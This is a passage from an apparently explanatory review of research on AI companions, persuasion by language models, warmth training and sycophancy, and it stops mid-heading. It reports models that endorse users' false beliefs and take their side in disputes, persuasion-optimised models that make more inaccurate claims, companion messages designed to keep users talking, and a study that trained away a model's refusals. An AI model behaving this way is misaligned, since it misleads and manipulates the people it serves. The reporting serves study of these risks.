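Here $W$ is well-being, $C$ is 1 for people who came mainly for companionship and 0 for everyone else, and $D$ is willingness to disclose, measured in standard deviations from the average. For most users, an increase of one standard deviation in willingness to disclose was associated with a well-being score 0.08 higher. For those seeking companionship, the score was 0.30 lower, because $0.08 - 0.38 = -0.30$, though this estimate is based on only about 130 people. When the researchers instead identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots, the difference between the two groups was much smaller and could have been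 due to chance.

Among users who weren't seeking companionship, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being (0.30 per step). Among companionship seekers, there was almost no association ($0.30 - 0.31 = -0.01$). Heavy users who sought companionship were therefore worse off than other heavy users, but no worse off than light users who sought it.

Stanford's own account of the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), claims more than the data support. It reports that users with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the study surveyed users only once, so it can't show that their loneliness increased. The article also links intense use to poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the paper's regression, intense use is associated with higher well-being, and more strongly so for people with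 small networks.

Even a solid correlation between heavy use and low well-being would not establish the cause, because a third factor may explain both. A man whose wife has just died, for example, might talk to a companion every night and score low on well-being because of his loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Following people over time helps, but influence can run in both directions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found chatbot use and loneliness were each associated with more of the other. Randomly assigning people to use companions for longer than a week would be more informative, and researchers have since done so for a month.

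### Attachment, addiction or habit

Some psychologists doubt that words such as "addiction" fit this behavior. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is too little evidence of people suffering harm or functioning worse in daily life. Talking to a companion every evening is a habit, but before calling it an addiction, a researcher would want to see that the person cannot stop, or that work, sleep or friendships are suffering.

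The questionnaires often blur this distinction. Many are smartphone or social media addiction scales with the name of the technology changed, and the scoping review warns that some that researchers wrote themselves may mix up emotional and practical dependence. An office worker who drafts every email with a chatbot could score high on such a scale without feeling anything for the chatbot. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, covers eight studies of emotional dependence on AI. Three measured it as an emotional bond, and five used frameworks designed for addiction.

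De Freitas argues that users' attachment to AI companions is real. A Harvard summary of his case lists four signs of attachment that psychologists look for: wanting to stay close to someone, feeling distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. He finds all four among users of companions. The reaction to Replika's update is good evidence of distress at separation, though the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out that distress over a changed companion may be an understandable response to loss.

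Such bonds can also be temporary. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One lost interest once her exams were over and she was under less stress. Another had started her relationship after a breakup and drifted away as she recovered. Thirteen of the 16 had had conflicts with their companions.

### How capable the models were

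Companion apps disclose little about their models. De Freitas and colleagues write only that Replika combines several approaches, including large language models. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021, in which users showed signs of emotional dependence and felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs. Those posts all predate ChatGPT, so whatever model Replika used then, it reasoned poorly by today's standards. Even so, some people told it secrets they had told nobody else.

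People say goodbye even to chatbots with little reasoning ability. Before their audit, De Freitas and colleagues counted goodbyes in real conversations. Users of Cleverbot, which has been online since 2008, said goodbye in 23% of conversations, compared with about 12% for both Flourish and the GPT-4-based companion, though the settings differed too much for a fair ranking. Jessie ran on GPT-4, but the messages that kept people talking were fixed sentences that a program as simple as ELIZA could have printed.

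Neither De Freitas's group nor Zhang's compared a stronger and a weaker model behind the same persona, so their results cannot show whether users would have become more attached to a better model. Chai's comparison of its small models with GPT-3.5 comes closer, but it measured only engagement and retention. Replika's users were sensitive to changes in their companions' manner. A company could test whether users are equally sensitive to changes in reasoning by giving half of them a smaller model, without telling them, while keeping each companion's name, memories and tone the same.

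## Political persuasion experiments: model size against training

Researchers studying political persuasion have compared weaker and stronger models that had the same training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Kobi Hackenburg works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Science* published the study later in 2025.

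### How the researchers measured a changed opinion

Each participant got one political position, for example on housing or immigration, and rated their agreement with three statements of it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated the statements again. They had to complete two exchanges to earn a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. On average they completed seven, which took about nine minutes.

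A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect of a model is

$$E = \bar{y}_{\text{model}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a group's average agreement at the end, adjusted for small differences in what people thought at the start. If the people who talked to a model end at 61 on average and the control group ends at 52, the effect is 9 points. That doesn't mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot.

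Talking mattered. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further in conversation than with a 200-word written argument, which moved them by 6.1 points.

### Ten models with the same training

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave ten pre-trained open models the same post-training on 100,000 general conversations unrelated to persuasion. Any difference in how well these models persuade should therefore come from pre-training, and mostly from its scale.

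The supplement to the accepted version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, lists the effect of each model. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and the Llama models from Meta.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pre-training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.5 | 7 | 1.24 |
| Qwen | 1.8 | 26 | 1.68 |
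| Qwen | 4 | 58 | 3.07 |
| Qwen | 7 | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen | 14 | 336 | 4.89 |
| Llama | 8 | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen | 32 | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen | 72 | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama | 70 | 6,300 | 7.95 |
| Llama | 405 | 36,450 | 8.70 |

A straight line fits these results reasonably well once compute is on a logarithmic scale:

$$E = 0.43 + 1.83 \log_{10} C$$

Here $C$ is pre-training compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The line gives 8.8 points for the largest Llama, close to the 8.7 the researchers measured. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 points, so each further gain of that size requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

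Scale clearly increases persuasion. The smallest model had an effect of only 1.24 points, which could be due to chance. But the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had more than 60% of the effect of the largest Llama, with less than a two-hundredth of the compute.

Training compute is also an imperfect predictor of how persuasive a model will be. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen took almost the same amount of compute to train, because Meta trained Llama on far more text, but Qwen shifted people's opinions about two points more.

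When the researchers added the commercial models, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the gain was 0.32 points and could have been zero. This is weak evidence that scale stops mattering for the best models, because every company trains its models differently and those differences can easily hide an effect of size.

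### What post-training adds

Post-training made a large difference to how persuasive one Qwen model was. The 72-billion-parameter model moved opinions by 6.26 points after the researchers' general-purpose training. Alibaba's own chat version, with the same size and pre-training compute, moved them by 8.68 points. That 2.42-point difference is larger than the gain from ten times as much compute.

The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which outsiders believe are the same size. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. That is more than the 3.19-point gain that the trend across all the models predicts for a model trained with a hundred times as much compute as today's best. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

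AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, slightly overstates the gap between the two versions when it describes it as larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase. The 3.50 figure apparently includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. The two versions scored about 11.8 and 8.6 as OpenAI released them, a gap roughly equal to the predicted gain. OpenAI also has not published the size of either version or what it changed between them, so the claim that they are the same size but trained differently is an informed guess.

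In their own training experiment, which doesn't depend on guesses about a company, the researchers selected replies with a reward model, as Chai had done, but trained it on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. They used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. They also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They tested each method alone, both together and neither, on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

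Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 points. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on the trend line for the ten uniformly trained models, a gain of 3 points would take more than forty times as much compute.

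This is the clearest evidence so far that training can make up for size, but the small model's replies were chosen by a large reward model, a version of GPT-4o. Chai's reward model, by contrast, was much smaller than its chatbot. Someone with access only to small models would need a small reward model that can predict changes of opinion, and the researchers did not test one.

The method had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models write very similar candidate responses, which leaves the reward model little to choose from.

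### Facts against listening and storytelling

The researchers also compared ways of arguing by randomly giving each model one of eight instructions. The plainest was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others were to tell stories, give evidence that similar people agree, or argue in the style of a parliamentary debate. Deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, meant drawing out the person's views and listening before making any argument. Moral reframing meant presenting the position as an expression of the person's own values. The information instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence.

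The information instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction.

To explain the differences in persuasiveness, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger changes of opinion, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all combinations of model, training and instruction, and for 75% among commercial models.

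Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age and party. They used this information in instructions, in fine-tuning and in the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points, and every method gained less than one point. This makes it less likely that personal information explains much of GPT-4's success in the debating experiment Mollick reported, which had far fewer participants.

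Scale cannot be the main cause of AI persuasion if training raises a model's persuasiveness as much as a forty- or hundredfold increase in compute. Charm also looks doubtful as an explanation. Models told to listen patiently and appeal to shared values, the instructions closest to charm, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while a model that recited evidence was more persuasive.

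However, the evidence against charm as a factor in persuasion is weaker than the evidence against model size. The instructions changed the models' arguments more than their friendliness, and every model kept the manner it had learned in training. The study did not compare warm and cold versions of the same model. Deep canvassing could also fail for a chatbot but work for a human canvasser, because people may see the chatbot as less empathetic.

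The number of claims also doesn't explain all of the training effect. In the open models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The reward model must have been selecting for something else too, perhaps tone or better-chosen arguments.

### Persuasive models were less accurate

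A version of GPT-4o with web search checked every claim the models made and rated 81% of them more accurate than not. Its ratings were close to those of the professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. This version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the older GPT-4o. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

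Larger models were more accurate when the training was the same, but that advantage disappeared among commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama and about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material.

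The researchers also picked out the combinations of model, training and instruction that looked most persuasive. These moved people's views by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

### From opinions to petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would act, whereas the *Science* study measured only opinions. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs. A control group chatted with a model about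 a neutral topic, such as recycling.

To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed all of these steps as signers.

The conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Unlike the opinion scores, these figures are percentages of people. The second experiment used newer models, but the researchers also changed the instructions and two of the petitions, so its larger effect doesn't show that newer models persuade better. In the first experiment, people also gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, although the clicking result depended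 on a single petition about child poverty.

The result that conflicts most with earlier research is that neither experiment found a clear relation between changing people's opinions and getting them to act. In the first, which had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the combinations that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures (a correlation of 0.05). The second compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which could easily be chance. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

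The comparison of instructions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, the instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition almost three times as much as other persuasive instructions did, but it raised signing by about the same amount (12 against 13 percentage points). In the second, the effects on signing were:

| Strategy | More people signing, per 100 |
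|---|---|
| A free mix of all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for bigger and bigger commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The four strategies not in the table, which included stirring emotion and asking people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing, fell between these extremes. Presenting facts about the issue, which worked best in the *Science* study, came last.

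Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with a distinction from political campaigning between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. For example, someone who has disliked facial recognition for years has little left to learn about it, but she might not have signed anything because nobody asked her. A chatbot that asks her and walks her through the next step can get her signature without changing her mind.

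Charm could have played a larger role in the petition experiments than in the opinion experiments, because getting a sympathetic person to act may depend on encouragement and a little social pressure, which a friendly persona could supply. But the results do not establish this. The best and worst strategies were only 7.5 percentage points apart, and all of them worked. Every model was also among the most capable of its time, so the experiments cannot show whether a small model would have gathered as many signatures.

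### Against debaters and professional fundraisers

These results don't show how persuasive the models were compared with humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who had good reason to win. In four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, participants chatted with either a leading AI model or a human, without being told which.

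The humans included ordinary members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

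| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human reliably beat the AI average. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used 50% more claims but became only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance.

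The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points, and the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

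Listeners also rated the slower AI lower, mainly for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, which both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. The slower AI seemed more human to people, but this did nothing to make up for the lost facts.

The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does suggest that the AI's lead over experts came from producing more text, since at equal length it argued about as well as a champion debater. Speed cannot explain why large models are more persuasive than small ones, because a small model can also produce 300 words almost at once. Small models are presumably less persuasive because their text has less substance.

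Making many claims may persuade people partly as a matter of style. In this study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could barely tell when the chatbot was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine whether each claim persuades on its own, whether more claims make it more likely that one will convince the listener, or whether a long list simply makes a case look strong. If the last explanation is right, people trust the chatbot because it seems well informed, and a persona that wins trust this way is charismatic in the sense used here, even if it is not especially warm.

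In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so information may help after all when it is about the act itself. But the AI used no other strategy, and people also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the information or these qualities increased donations.

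All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The humans might have done better with friends, because a friend can draw on years of trust. A companion chatbot that someone has confided in every night for months can perhaps draw on similar trust.

### How long the changes lasted

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the same issues again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

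Some of this decline happens within a month. In the *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points at first, and 3.2 points of that remained a month later. The written argument moved them by 6.1 points, of which 3.0 remained. The advantage of conversation over the written argument therefore shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2.

A change of 1.9 points after most of a year is still notable for a single chat of about 15 minutes. The follow-ups measured the effects of single conversations, so it is unknown whether regular conversations would renew or increase the effect. That is the more important question for companion apps, because their users come back every day.

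### Two checks from other researchers

Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, so it helps to compare it with other work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It found virtually no difference on average, with AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary).

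This result probably doesn't contradict the experiments with debaters. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest models it covered were already old when the debaters competed. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and most of those messages were under 200 words. In a text that short, a model can't use the advantage found in the later experiments, the ability to produce a great many claims in a conversation.

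The individual results varied widely, and the kind of model did not explain the variation on its own. When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for topic and format, the older GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 family. This is weak evidence that capability is irrelevant, because the calculation estimates five separate influences from twelve data points, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. The human opponents also differed from study to study, so a model could seem persuasive because its opponents were weak.

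Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested one model at successive stages of training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied a variant of the preference optimization that Chai adopted in 2024, using pairs of stronger and weaker arguments for the same claim. 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, which came from the model at one of these stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

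| Source of the texts | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same, after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| The same, after preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate persuasive examples made a clear difference of 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimization, which learns from comparisons of better and worse replies, added almost nothing. As in the *Science* study, a small model with the right training outdid a much larger one without it. The studies differ on which training methods worked, since in the *Science* study imitating persuasive examples failed but selecting replies by score succeeded.

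The different starting points may explain part of this. The Llama models in the *Science* study could already argue for a position, whereas this one had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, so it had more to learn from good examples. Dalmiere and colleagues also built the preference optimization pairs from the same arguments they had used for fine-tuning, which left the model little new to learn.

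The GPT-4 result is harder to believe. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, even with personal information about each reader, while GPT-4o's written arguments moved opinions by 6 points in the *Science* study. A follow-up analysis of the GPT-4 experiment puts the model ahead of the neutral text at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, which does not fit the averages in the table. The researchers did not preregister their plan, and the participants read texts instead of having a conversation. The experiment adds some support for the idea that a small model can learn to persuade, but it does not show which kind of training works best.

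### People were paid to be there

The main weakness of the large experiments is that participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and most stayed, but they had already set the time aside. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend ten minutes reading a chatbot's statistics about public-sector pay. AISI raises this doubt about its own results, and the petition study has the same limitation.

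People's willingness to talk to a chatbot matters a good deal when comparing facts with charm, because the experiments measured what happens once a conversation has started. In an invented example, a dry, well-informed chatbot moves opinions by 10 points, but only 1 person in 100 is willing to talk to it, so its average effect across all 100 people is 0.1 points. A likeable chatbot moves opinions by just 5 points, but 20 in 100 are willing to talk to it, so its average effect is 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the reach of online material varies far more than its persuasiveness.

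Chai's users spend long sessions with its chatbots without being paid. An experiment could offer people a political conversation inside such an app and count those who declined or left as well as those who stayed. This would come much closer to measuring the influence of a charming chatbot.

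## Experiments on a warm tone alone

Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute compared a warm and a cold version of the same model, but they tested the models' answers, not the people reading them. None of the political persuasion experiments made this comparison.

### Retraining models to sound like a close friend

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies as if the user's most supportive friend had written them. They instructed GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance and the word "we", and to leave every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), a Qwen model (32 billion), Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

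The researchers checked that the models had become warmer by using an old language model, GPT-2, to estimate whether each reply was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The models then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with known answers. The warm versions made more errors on all four topics. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. When the researchers asked the warm Mistral-Small whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina, it replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

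The abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, but that range fits only some models and conditions. Many of the worst results came when the researchers added a personal remark to the question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot.

Warm models were also more sycophantic. The researchers added false beliefs to some questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to endorse the false belief.

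### The loss did not shrink steadily with size

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one lost after warmth training, roughly in order of size.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
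| Llama, 8 billion | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, the smallest model lost almost no accuracy and the next smallest lost the most. The two Llama models are the fairest comparison, because they come from the same family and had the same warmth training. The larger one lost more accuracy on plain questions but less when the user was sad. GPT-4o lost the least accuracy when users were sad, but the researchers had to fine-tune it through OpenAI's service, which uses a different method, so its size may not be the reason.

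Size mattered much more for overall accuracy. The warm GPT-4o answered 88% of plain questions correctly, while the best of the four smaller models answered 83% correctly before warmth training. Even when a sad user stated a false belief, the warm GPT-4o was more accurate than any of the smaller models in their original form.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was brief, direct and free of emotion. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 lower. They made fewer errors than the warm versions in every condition, though the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

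Other explanations for the increase in errors also had little support. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and their scores in general knowledge and mathematics held steady, except for the small Llama's on one test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment lacked a group trained on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They added one, using a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. Training on the unchanged replies lowered scores about as much as training on warm ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 74% to 65% on a test of common misconceptions after either kind of training. A DeepSeek model fell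 from 82% to 55% in mathematics after training on the unchanged replies, and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, rambling conversations and short test questions.

This weakens the case against warmth but does not overturn it. In the Oxford experiment, the cold models learned from the same conversations without a comparable loss of accuracy, so the conversations alone cannot explain that result. Shi and colleagues had no cold group, and they used about ten times as many conversations, which may have reduced accuracy more regardless of tone. A cold style might also improve accuracy by itself, as it seems to have done for the larger Llama. The gap between warm and cold models would then be larger than the harm done by warmth.

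Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that warmth is harmful mainly when a model uses it for everything. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Some models learned to be warm throughout, while others learned a tone suited to each subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. This time, consistent warmth did little harm on most tests, but on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower than before training. The varied-tone models did better on this test in all three cases.

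Warmth training can therefore reduce accuracy, but how much depends on the method. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made models warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. Written instructions had less consistent effects than training. When Ibrahim and colleagues told models to be warm instead of training them, the larger Llama's accuracy on the plain questions rose by 4.4 percentage points, while Qwen's fell by 4.1.

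### A friendly assistant against the experts

A warm model that makes more mistakes could still be more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this with 407 British adults. Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money in case the project went wrong, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

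They then chatted with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Everyone got the same prewritten arguments, but the researchers varied the presentation in two ways. The warm assistant praised the user's questions and added emojis, while the neutral one did neither. The tailored assistant used analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might have read about flood barriers in terms of a hospital ward.

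Afterwards, participants decided and rated the experts again.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor tailoring, persuaded people most. Adding only warmth reduced its effect by 7.5 points, and adding only tailoring reduced it by 7.1. If these losses had added up to 14.6 points, the assistant with both features would have left people about 3 points more confident in the experts. Instead, their confidence fell by 8.2 points. Warmth therefore made the untailored assistant less persuasive, but it did not hurt the tailored one and may have helped it slightly.

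Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that personal references seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one. The estimates are also imprecise, since the true loss from warmth alone could be from about 1 to 14 points. Warmth made no clear difference when the results for tailored and untailored assistants were pooled. The result is good evidence that this kind of warmth did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

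People's decisions hardly varied with the assistant's manner. In all four groups, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Only about one in ten of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. Everyone talked to some version of the assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds simply from being asked twice.

### What emojis and praise can test

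This experiment was a weak test of charisma, because people trusted the warm assistant no more than the neutral one. The neutral assistant also seemed fairly friendly. People rated its warmth at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the warm version.

The topic may also have mattered. Emojis can make someone seem less competent in a formal setting, and they probably look out of place in a discussion of flood risk. Someone who opens a companion app after a bad day wants a different kind of conversation. The flood-risk assistant did not comfort users or disclose anything about itself, and it had no shared history with them.

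Ibrahim's group at Oxford and Yazan's group also meant nearly opposite things by warmth. Ibrahim's group asked for empathy and banned emojis and most greetings, while Yazan's group used greetings, praise and emojis instead of empathy. So the Harborview result does not show how people would respond to the kind of warmth that made the Oxford models less accurate.

An earlier experiment by the same group found that a chatbot's warmth could influence people on questions they knew little about. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six obscure quiz questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A warm or neutral chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. People could check its answers online, but whether they did depended mostly on their existing habits and trust in chatbots. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong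 answers more often than with the neutral one's.

### Taking the user's side

Friendly wording and agreement often occur together, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on questions about personal problems. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others judge who was wrong. The forum had blamed the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

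They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The model's instructions, which appear in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the user's behavior as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse.

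Agreement made people surer that they had been right. Compared with the critical version, the supportive version raised their ratings on a seven-point scale by 1.5 to 2 points among those who read a reply and by 1 point among those who chatted about their own conflict. Agreement also made people less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points after reading a reply and by half a point after a live chat. In messages to the other person, 50% of the people whose chatbot had agreed with them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

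People preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. They rated its replies as better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Many described it as objective or honest even though it had only taken their side.

The experiments had no neutral group, so these figures measure the difference between a supporter and a critic. Some of that difference may come from the critic making people doubt themselves or putting them off. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

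In one of the reading experiments, Cheng and colleagues also tested friendliness separately from agreement. Half of the 804 participants got replies in a neutral, machine-like style, and the rest got the same content in the tone of a close friend. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how likely they thought they were to return to the chatbot. Tone clearly mattered only for ratings of the chatbot's moral character, where agreement made less difference if the reply was friendly.

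### How warmth could keep people wrong

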